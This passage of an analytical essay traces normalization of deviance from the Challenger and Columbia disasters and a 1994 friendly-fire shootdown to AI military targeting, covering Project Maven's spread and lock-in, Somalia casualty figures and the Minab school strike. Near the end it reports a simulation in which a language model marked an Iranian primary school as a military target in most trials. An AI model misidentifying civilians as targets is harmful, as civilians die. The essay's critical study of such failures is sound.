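| April 1985 flight, inspected in June | A main ring eroded by 0.171 inches that had never sealed, and a backup ring eroded by 0.032 inches | A formal "launch constraint", which the booster manager waived for each of the next six flights |

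Engineers set the limit of 0.090 inches by analyzing damage that had already happened and calculating that gas could not erode a ring any deeper. A laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, which left a margin of about 5 percent. When they found a ring with damage nearly twice the limit, they explained that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that the failed prediction for one type of joint should have made them doubt the same analysis for the other.

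The engineers blamed the April 1985 damage on a leak test. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check the seal, and the engineers concluded that a test at 100 pounds per square inch had let the surrounding putty hide a faulty ring. They raised the pressure to 200. But the air also blew holes in the putty, which protected the rings from hot gas. The nozzle joints had ring problems on 12 percent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds, 56 percent at 100 pounds, and 88 percent at 200. Both NASA and Thiokol knew that the test could cause the damage, but they accepted this to be sure that each joint could pass the test.

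Diane Vaughan spent almost a decade on the case. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she identified a sequence of five steps that NASA repeated:

1. Engineers found a signal of possible danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They officially acknowledged it.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

A successful flight then made the accepted risk a precedent for the next review. Reviewers compared new damage with what the previous review had allowed, so nobody had to justify the full change from an undamaged ring to a badly burned one. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People who study other dangerous industries have since adopted the term, and some have applied it to companies that develop AI.

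### Whether anyone broke the rules

The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. The commission's report left the impression that managers under schedule pressure had ignored both their engineers and their own rules.

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she chose the Challenger case because she believed it was an example of misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all three had followed NASA's rules. "Acceptable risk" was a standard phrase in the charts for every part of the shuttle. Because NASA regarded the vehicle as experimental, it had adopted a procedure before the first launch for deciding which remaining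 risks to accept. A waiver was a signed document that recorded an extra review. "Catastrophe" in an engineer's warning was the official label for the failure of any of more than 700 parts.

She also found that managers and engineers had agreed with each other. The engineers who objected to the launch the night before the disaster had produced the earlier assessments that called the rings an acceptable risk.

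Vaughan explains the long agreement by three conditions. Repeated reviews gave people a shared belief that the joint was safe, so new damage looked familiar. Budget cuts and the launch schedule made compromises between cost, time and safety seem a normal part of engineering. And information became weaker as it moved up the hierarchy, a problem she calls structural secrecy. The commission's documents show this happening after the January 1985 flight, the coldest until then. An 18-page briefing warned the booster program's managers that low temperature made gas more likely to blow past the rings. By the time the analysis reached the top review at headquarters, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

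Her correction is persuasive on the main point, but it goes slightly too far. Under a 1980 letter, a launch constraint stood until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not happen on the next flight. The booster manager told the commission he took this to mean he must show that the latest damage was within past experience, which is a much easier test. NASA also required staff to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but those managers apparently never learned of this one. So the people involved followed the review procedure faithfully but lost sight of its purpose.

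The dispute matters for what an organization should do next. If managers cheated, it can replace them. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later comparison of NASA's two shuttle disasters, reports that after 1986 the agency moved or retired the managers responsible, rewrote procedures and improved its tracking of problems. But many of the improvements eroded as budgets fell and successful flights accumulated. In February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and a few months before the disaster NASA had downgraded the problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item". A few days after the loss, the shuttle program manager held up a piece of foam and said "We were comfortable with it" to explain why he doubted it was the cause.

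### When practice moves away from the written rule

At NASA the written standard changed, and officials signed off at every stage. In other organizations the written rule stays the same while people gradually stop following it. In *Friendly Fire*, US Army officer Scott Snook calls this "practical drift", which he defines as the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure.

Snook studied the American air patrol over northern Iraq, which protected Kurdish refugees after the 1991 Gulf War. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters there and killed all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an airborne radar plane was supervising both flights. Investigators spent almost two years looking into the shootdown without finding a culprit. Snook concluded that everyone had behaved much as theory would predict.

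*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, reexamined the official investigations and showed how several small adjustments combined.

- The rules said that fighters must sweep the zone before any allied aircraft entered. Helicopters flew to one border town so often that commanders had made an exception for them, but nobody told the fighter pilots.
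- Controllers on the radar plane were supposed to pass each aircraft to a colleague when it entered the zone. They did not do this for helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed near the border and handing them over twice seemed a waste of effort. On April 14 the helicopters flew deep into the zone, and the controller responsible for it did not know they were there.
- Pilots learned a simplified version of the rules for opening fire. The lead F-15 pilot fired before the officer who was supposed to approve the attack had time to respond.
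- The first-time radar crew had experienced colleagues on board to tell them how things were really done. One was taking a break in the galley, and another had gone to read and sleep.

Leveson and her coauthors describe shortcuts that had worked and seemed safe until the day the helicopters did something unusual. Helicopter pilots had given warning six months earlier, when they complained that American fighters kept locking radar onto them. The overall commander flew regularly on the helicopters and thought the radar plane was monitoring them well. He also attended the briefings of an F-16 squadron that received the helicopters' schedules, and he assumed that every squadron received them, but the F-15 pilots did not.

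Snook attributes the missing handover to a broken computer terminal, which had forced two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues dispute this part of his explanation. They report that controllers normally kept helicopters on the first controller's list even when everything worked, and that no one had ever written a handover procedure for helicopters. If so, the controllers had improvised where a rule was missing, and the people who should have written one were partly responsible for the failure.

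An auditor would have needed different checks to catch the problems behind the two disasters. In Iraq, comparing the controllers' actions with the general rule on handovers would have revealed a gap. At NASA, the same kind of check would have found completed forms and proper approvals, and the auditor would have had to compare the current practice with the original design to detect the problem. The short check that B. described in Gaza resembles the Iraq case, since the Israeli army's written procedure still called for an independent examination of each target.

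### Evidence from other industries

*The Challenger Launch Decision* and *Friendly Fire* each study a famous failure. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) examines how far the idea extends. From 147 separate publications found in four databases, it kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries. Fourteen of these concern health care, and the others cover industries including oil and gas, railways, aviation and firefighting.

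The same few factors appeared across industries including rail, firefighting and aviation: people become used to a risk, managers press for output, leaders and workplace culture tolerate shortcuts, and nothing bad happens. Rail researchers reported that drivers gradually changed how they read signals so that trains could move faster, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal. Firefighters skipped safety checks before entering damaged buildings. Experienced pilots got used to bad weather and took more risks in it than newer ones.

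In one of the 33 papers, Heimann offers an explanation for why strict organizations loosen. They start out afraid of causing an accident and build in expensive precautions. When few accidents follow, managers begin to see the precautions as the mistake, because they see the cost every day but not the benefit. Several other papers suggest that a new safeguard can speed this up, since staff feel protected by it and relax the older ones. This could happen when a police force or army adds a human reviewer to an automated system, if the engineers and the reviewer each count on the other to catch errors.

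The review shows how widely people have used the concept but does not test whether it is correct. Thirteen of the papers are purely conceptual, and most of the rest look back at accidents, malpractice claims or failed projects. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the papers' quality, because the usual tools do not suit conceptual work. Investigators who look back from an accident will nearly always find a shortcut that somebody had come to accept. To learn how dangerous such shortcuts are, researchers would also need to study workplaces where people took them and no accident followed, or where somebody noticed and restored the old standard.

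### Two calculations

A little arithmetic shows how small steps add up. Suppose a reviewer will approve any change that is no more than 10 percent above the level accepted last time. After *n* approvals the level is

*original level × 1.1ⁿ*

After eight steps the level is 2.14 times the original, though no reviewer approved an increase of more than 10 percent. After 24 steps it is nearly ten times the original. A reviewer who compared each proposal with the starting level would have stopped the process at the second step. The accepted damage to the rings rose in uneven jumps instead of by a fixed percentage, but NASA's reviewers also compared each flight with the last one.

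The second calculation concerns what a clean record can prove. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. If each flight had the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The largest *p* that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

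Twenty-four successful flights were too few to rule out a loss rate of about 12 percent, or one flight in eight or nine. The true rate may have been much lower. The shuttle flew 135 missions in all and lost two, or about 1.5 percent. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 70 percent.

| True loss rate | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
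| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 12 in 100 | 5% |

People easily overrate a short clean record, because a system ten times as dangerous would usually produce one too. Twenty-four safe shuttle flights do little to distinguish a loss rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100, since they are likely at either rate. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence takes about 300 flights without a loss. Feynman reported that some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure from the flight record alone would have taken around 300,000 launches without a loss.

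The formula also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones. The joint temperature on Challenger was 31 degrees Fahrenheit (about −1 °C), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53 degrees, so no earlier flight had taken place in similar conditions. The record did contain a warning, because damage had been more common at lower temperatures. By the commission's count, the rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66 degrees or more, and on all four flights at 63 degrees or less. On the night before the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damage, which showed no pattern by temperature.

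A third reason is that people count near misses as successes. When a shuttle returned safely with a burned ring, engineers could take that as proof that a burned ring was safe. Vaughan notes that a damaged flight was often followed by one with little or no damage, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, they took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. By the night before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof had reversed. Managers told the engineers who feared the cold that they needed evidence, but the engineers had no test data for such low temperatures.

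### What experiments find about small steps

Case studies can't show whether gradual change makes people more tolerant than sudden change does, because each disaster happened only once. Psychologists have compared the two in the laboratory.

In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman ran four studies in which participants acted as auditors. They saw pictures of jars of coins and decided whether to approve other people's estimates of the money inside. The estimates became badly inflated in small steps for some participants and all at once for others. Participants were more likely to approve inflated estimates after the gradual rise, partly because they had not noticed the change. In 2025 Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in papers other than this one. She denies the misconduct. The coin study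 still needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

David Welsh and colleagues studied the wrongdoers themselves in *The Slippery Slope* (2015). In one of its four studies, participants reported how many problems they had solved over three rounds and could lie to earn more. One group could earn 25 cents a problem in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another group could earn nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 a problem in the third. About 60 percent of the first group cheated in the final round, compared with about 30 percent of the second. Welsh and his colleagues attribute the difference to Bandura's concept of moral disengagement, arguing that people who had excused a small lie found it easier to excuse a larger one. They also found that cheating escalated less when the experimenters first encouraged people to think about avoiding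 mistakes and losses.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, points the opposite way. Participants competed for a contract and could bribe the official who awarded it. Across four experiments, they were more likely to offer a severe bribe when they could do so straight away than when they had first had the chance to offer a minor one, even though the payoff was the same. This may be because people have to justify a single serious offense only once, but have to justify themselves repeatedly when they escalate gradually.

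The two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other, because the games differed. People in Welsh's sudden-change group also had no reason to lie in the first two rounds, and may have carried a habit of honesty into the third. But Köbis's experiments rule out the idea that serious wrongdoing always or even normally begins with small steps. Events outside the laboratory also fit both patterns, since the accepted damage to the O-rings rose over several years while the Israeli limit rose in an afternoon. An investigator who assumes that every standard loosened gradually may overlook a person who decided to loosen one.

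### What repetition does to moral judgment

Drift in an organization changes what people do, and there is direct evidence on whether they also come to think that behavior is less wrong.

Daniel Effron found that people judge a wrong more leniently if they have read about it before. His 2022 paper on this "moral repetition effect" reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants. They rated acts including business misconduct and everyday wrongdoing as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already seen the same description. The act seemed to upset them less the second time. When Effron told participants to base their judgments on reason, not emotion, the effect disappeared.

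Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Effron (2023) then tested the effect outside the laboratory by texting news headlines about corporate wrongdoing to 607 American adults during their daily lives. After 15 days, participants rated the wrongs they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than new ones, and more repetitions generally made them more lenient. Repetition also made them more likely to believe headlines that the researchers had invented. The study confirms the effect in a new setting, although one of the researchers had discovered it. The shift is small, and reading a headline about a wrong is very different from committing it or suffering from it.

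If the result holds for violence or surveillance, publicity has mixed effects. Early reports of wrongful strikes or false matches inform people, but repeated reports may make them care less. Effron's result with reasoned judgment suggests one reason to write a standard down before a practice begins, because a written limit stays the same as people get used to the practice, unless someone rewrites it.

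There is also evidence that standards can tighten. David Levari and colleagues reported in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018) that people widen a category as examples of it become rare. The researchers showed participants a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked which ones were blue. When blue dots became rarer, participants began to call purple ones blue, even when they had been warned about this and paid to be consistent. Likewise, as threatening faces became rare, participants saw neutral ones as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected proposals they would earlier have approved.

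This effect could make people stricter about a harmful technology. As false matches become less common, a reviewer who still looks for them may start to object to borderline cases. In 2022 Levari traced it to people judging each case against others they have seen recently, which is very close to what NASA's reviewers did. Comparison with recent cases therefore makes people stricter when bad cases become rare, and should make them more lenient when bad cases become common, as eroded rings did in 1985. Both results depend on someone still examining the cases.

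### When someone else bears the harm

NASA had unusually good information about its mistakes. Ships recovered the boosters from the sea, and technicians measured the damage to each O-ring in thousandths of an inch. If the rings failed, NASA would lose its own astronauts, and the whole country would know. Even so, one booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because a booster whose parachute failed sank and was expensive to replace. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said, which "didn't have serious economic consequences".

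Some uses of AI leave the organization with much less evidence of its mistakes. If a targeting system picks the wrong man, only his family and neighbors may know, and they may be dead too. The Israeli officers told the New York Times that the army rarely tried to count civilian deaths when it reviewed a strike. Shaun Thompson, whom London police stopped after a false alert, could at least sue, although his detention does not count as an arrest.

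In Vaughan's sequence, an organization first receives a signal of danger and then explains it away. Without such a signal, an organization can lower a threshold or shorten a check and immediately see the benefits, such as more targets or arrests, while the harms go unrecorded. "Normalization of deviance" is then too generous a description, because it implies that someone saw the deviation and judged it acceptable.

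A record without harms proves little when most harms go unrecorded, as extending the second calculation shows. Suppose a system has handled 24 cases with no recorded harm, but only one harm in ten reaches the organization's records. If the system had harmed someone in every case, the chance of recording no harm would still be 0.9²⁴, or about 8 percent. The record therefore could not rule out harm in every case at the usual 95 percent standard. With 300 cases and the same reporting rate, it would still be compatible with harm in about one case in ten.

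If an organization's records never capture harm, a million clean entries are no better evidence of safety than one. To find out how much harm occurs, the organization would have to check directly, for example by sending investigators to a random sample of strike sites or asking a sample of people stopped by police what happened to them. It would also have to compare the results with the standard it announced at the start, because last year's results may already reflect a lower standard.

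## How a contested system becomes hard to remove: Project Maven

If an army investigated a sample of its strike sites and found that a targeting system was killing more civilians than expected, it would need to be able to fight without the system to act on that finding. The American military's Project Maven began in 2017 as a small experiment with drone video. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people used the software that grew out of it, and the software had replaced several older systems.

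Most of what outsiders know about the project's early years comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), which draws on hundreds of interviews. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, praises its neutrality but notes that the project's leaders may have shown Manson a curated view. Other sources are scarce because the project's budget is classified and it has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

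### From a white dot to a target list

Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted AI to process drone video. A colleague paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. That was enough to impress Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved Project Maven in April 2017. In a talk published by the Modern War Institute, one of the project's leaders later recalled that the team wanted a "100X solution" and found nothing ready to use in the military's own laboratories.

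To build an object detector, developers train a model on many video frames in which people have marked the vehicles, buildings and human figures. The model learns which patterns of pixels go with each label, then marks objects in new footage and gives each a confidence score. It can label something as probably a vehicle, but it can't determine whose vehicle it is or why it is there.

Work wanted the software in the field by the end of 2017. In December the team installed it at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties. Colin Carroll, who led the project's integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. So the team first tried an unproven system where mistakes would harm the military least.

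Maven's first users found it worthless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them discover that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles, and during one raid it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes Shabibi's article, adds that the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions.

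By the end of 2018 the software had reached more than 60 sites. Most users saw its detections inside whatever video program they already had, and Cukor wanted a single screen instead. Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had helped bring to American forces in Afghanistan in 2011, largely won the contest to build it. The result, the Maven Smart System, does much more than mark objects. In Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and in the Pentagon's own descriptions, the work runs roughly as follows:

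1. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data on one map.
2. Detection models label objects, and a user can confirm or reject the labels.
3. An officer asks for a list of targets of some type, such as missile batteries, and the system ranks them by importance.
4. It proposes a unit to carry out each strike, along with a weapon and a route.
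5. After the strike it processes the damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes.

Maven counts as a decision-support system because a person still approves each strike. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Maven became a targeting tool in stages. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used it to send the Ukrainians location data on possible targets, 267 of them on the busiest day. The Americans called these "points of interest" to avoid implying that they had entered the war, an example of what Bandura calls euphemistic labeling. Ukraine's cause was popular in the West, and Kraus treats the war there as the breakthrough after which Maven spread through the American armed forces.

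### Google leaves and the software stays

Google was one of the first companies to work on Maven. When its employees found out in 2018, thousands signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war. Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive" uses. It then decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to use AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance.

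The project lost Google as a supplier because of the protest, but the software stayed in use. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge from its principles, less than seven years after making it.

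Google's description of the work also soon became outdated. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it began helping Ukraine, later agreed wholeheartedly when Manson suggested that Maven was a weapons system. The software had moved from sorting video to proposing what to attack, which is function creep in Koops's strict sense. Employees' 2018 objections to what the project might become were closer to the truth than Google's reassurance.

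Critics and supporters of the protest can both find evidence in what followed. The employees made a large company give up a contract, and one member of the Maven team complained years later that their resistance had seriously delayed the use of AI on drone video. But the exemption from information requests began soon after the controversy. If the publicity led to the secrecy, the protest made the project harder for later critics to examine.

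### Why stopping became expensive

The economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1989 how a technology can become locked in. Each new user makes it more attractive to the next, because there are more trained people and more products that work with it, so an early lead can become permanent even if a rival would have served better. A rational organization will change systems only if

*value of the best alternative − cost of switching > value of the present system*

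A worse system can survive for years when switching to a better one is expensive. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that this happens often, because somebody can usually make money by organizing a worthwhile switch. Their argument is weaker for Project Maven, because the civilians whom a faulty target list endangers can't pay for a better one, and their deaths count in the decision to switch only if the military records them and gives them weight.

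Maven became harder to replace as its funding and number of users grew. The table's contract figures come from Tom's Hardware. Its user numbers come from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the American research institute CSIS, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

| Date | Money | Users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First contract for the system, $480 million | – |
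| May 2025 | Contract ceiling rises to $1.3 billion | More than 20,000 |
| July 2025 | $10 billion Army agreement with Palantir combines 75 contracts | – |
| January 2026 | – | About 50,000 |
| September 2026 | Deadline for making the system a "program of record" | More than 100,000 |

A program of record has its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget plans. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered Maven to become one in a memo of March 9, 2026, writing that the change would provide "stable funding and resourcing". Congress must still approve the money each year, but opponents of an established program have to persuade somebody to cancel it, rather than just ask why an experiment deserves another year. Opponents of London's facial recognition pilots faced the same burden,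 although the pilots had no formal status.

Formal status can also bring better control. According to a news story on ArcaMax, Feinberg promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability in his memo, and put the Army in charge of all Maven contracts. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. The Pentagon can test whether the software performs as designed and still have no procedure for deciding to stop using it.

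Training is the most visible investment but probably not the most important. In February 2026 the Army held a week of instruction for trainers and assigned its senior instructors to develop a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. If all 100,000 users took such a course, the training would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 working years. That is little for a department with more than two million people, and the department could retrain those users on something else. But it can't quickly restore officers' practice in doing the same work without the software, which they lose as the old method disappears from their courses and exercises.

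Maven became harder to remove when it replaced older systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). While an older system still runs, a commander who distrusts Maven can go back to it. Once the older system is gone, giving up Maven would leave the commander without a tool for that work, and a commander is unlikely to accept that in the middle of a war.

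Other work has also moved onto the platform. Croxton describes its spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting, and DefenseScoop reports that the Marine Corps has ordered its units to use a new app for situation reports that runs inside Maven. A supply officer with no opinion about target lists may still oppose shutting Maven down. Critics of one function now have to argue about all of them or show how to separate it from the rest.

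Careers and reputations have also become tied to the system. Cukor ran the project until late 2021, and it grew faster after he left, as Tolbert and Zucker would expect of an arrangement approaching sedimentation. In 2022 a sharp skeptic took charge of the agency that had absorbed much of the work, and within a few years was fully convinced. The software may have improved, or it may be hard to run something for years and keep doubting it. Palantir had a stake too, since its business with the Pentagon had appeared to be winding down before Maven, in one participant's words, "brought Palantir back to life".

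Allies also make Maven harder to remove, in a way the Pentagon doesn't control. NATO bought its own version in spring 2025. Armies that plan together using similar maps and target formats would all have to adjust if the United States changed systems, so other governments now have a reason to want it to keep Maven.

Useful systems also become hard to replace, so the difficulty of replacing Maven doesn't prove that its users are trapped. Many of them plainly like it. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told Harper's conference audience that "everybody wants this" once they see what it can do. Maven's survival, like that of the security powers Posner and Vermeule defended, could mean that people value it or that nobody can remove it. A good way to tell which is to check whether the military has measured the system's results, including the harm.

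### What the figures from Somalia can show

Airwars has tracked reported American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so its data can be used to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The Intercept published this analysis in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The third row of the table is the second row divided by the first.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
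|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The headline is right about the timing, but the timing does not show that AI caused the rise, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it does. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would hit its target and harm no civilians. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths without AI.

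Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The remaining 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher toll per strike. Even that part is uncertain, because with so few strikes in the first period, a rise from one strike in seven to one in five would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

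Maven's first users in Somalia also disconnected it, so some of the strikes counted after its arrival can't have involved it. The number of strikes seems to follow what presidents permit. Strikes in Somalia remained few during the Biden years, even as Maven spread through the armed forces. In 2025 the Trump administration again lifted restrictions on strikes outside declared war zones, and American forces carried out 124 in Somalia that year. That was more than under Presidents Biden, Obama and Bush combined, according to DeCamp (2026) in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*, published by Antiwar.com, a site that opposes American military intervention. Software that finds more targets may still let commanders make fuller use of the permission they are given.

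The data also cannot show that AI made strikes safer, and Shabibi is right that its advocates have offered no evidence from Somalia that it did. To settle the question, a researcher would need to know which strikes used the software and compare them with similar strikes under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely releases this information and may not always have it. In February 2024 a Central Command official, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped to identify targets in a series of strikes in Iraq. According to Airwars, this was the first such public statement about particular strikes. The military later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports that Central Command, when asked about AI's part in those strikes, said that it "did not know".

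Official casualty counts don't help much either. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of operations in Somalia had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child. Airwars counted at least 79 deaths in two of those years. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates in 2025.

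One incident shows how a detection can lead to deaths. In October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most surveillance that night pointed at the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had found a vehicle, as it was built to do, but somebody had to judge within minutes who was inside, on a night when approaching cars looked like threats.

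### The war with Iran and the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a late-November Newsweek assessment (O'Connor, 2026). By the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of those strikes. In Somalia, where the software was first used in the field, there had been 153 strikes in two years.

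A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared much of the list beforehand and many people worked at once, so each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention. But the pace limited how long anyone could spend rechecking an old entry.

On the first morning at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and a pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and Iran has put the toll at 168 or more. The school building stood within 100 yards of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's military. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which shows that the building was inside the base until a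 wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

American officials have told several news organizations that the United States carried out the strike. As of June, the military had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Accounts broadly agree that the military's intelligence was out of date and still showed the school as part of the base. The role of software is much less clear.

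*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, on a list that Central Command had built over decades and military lawyers had examined. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. By their account, the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and analysts erred by missing a new wall, a separate entrance and public information about the school.

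Klare found the evidence less settled. He reports that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but also that, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment, the site entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Writing about six months later, O'Connor cites media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. By then, the Pentagon had still not released its investigation's findings.

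These accounts may be compatible. An analyst's failure to update a record years earlier could have put the school in the database, and software that ranked and scheduled targets could then have carried the mistake forward so quickly that people had little chance to catch it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, said the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can say whether the strike would have happened without Maven.

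Albergotti also argued that an AI system would probably not have made this error, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, but this is doubtful. IBTimes UK reports in *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from the company Anthropic, marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 percent of trials in a simulation by the evaluation company Vals AI. The simulation tested one general-purpose model, so it is weak evidence of how Maven behaves in use, but it is a reason not to trust software to notice a school by itself.

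Central Command responded to the deadliest known error of the campaign by tightening its targeting procedures and making more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using more AI for this could be sensible, because computers are good at comparing old and new satellite images.

### The military's case

Supporters of Maven make two main claims, that it saves enormous amounts of time and that it can reduce mistakes. On the first, Rudaw reports a comparison by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. He said that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks in the Iran war. On those figures, the labor fell from between 300 and 600 person-months to half a person-month, a reduction of at least 600-fold. Palantir sells the system, and Sankar's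 comparison doesn't establish that both lists were checked equally carefully. Even if the true reduction were only 60-fold, it would be very large.

Speed has military value because striking missile launchers faster than an enemy can move or repair them may protect soldiers and cities. Donahue argued that adversaries would force the United States to automate, and planners who worry about a war with China find that persuasive.

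The claim about mistakes starts from the fact that people make many of them. During the withdrawal from Kabul in August 2021, an American drone strike in which Maven had no part killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote that the civilians would have lived if the project had reached drone cameras sooner. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 study, gives better evidence for the general idea that AI could prevent such mistakes. It used thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how each kind of harm came about. In one incident, a pilot mistook the location of civilians and friendly troops for that of a reported threat and fired on them. Software that compared the two locations could have warned him.

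Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks such tools are possible but told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies current procedures will repeat those assumptions faster. He thinks "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

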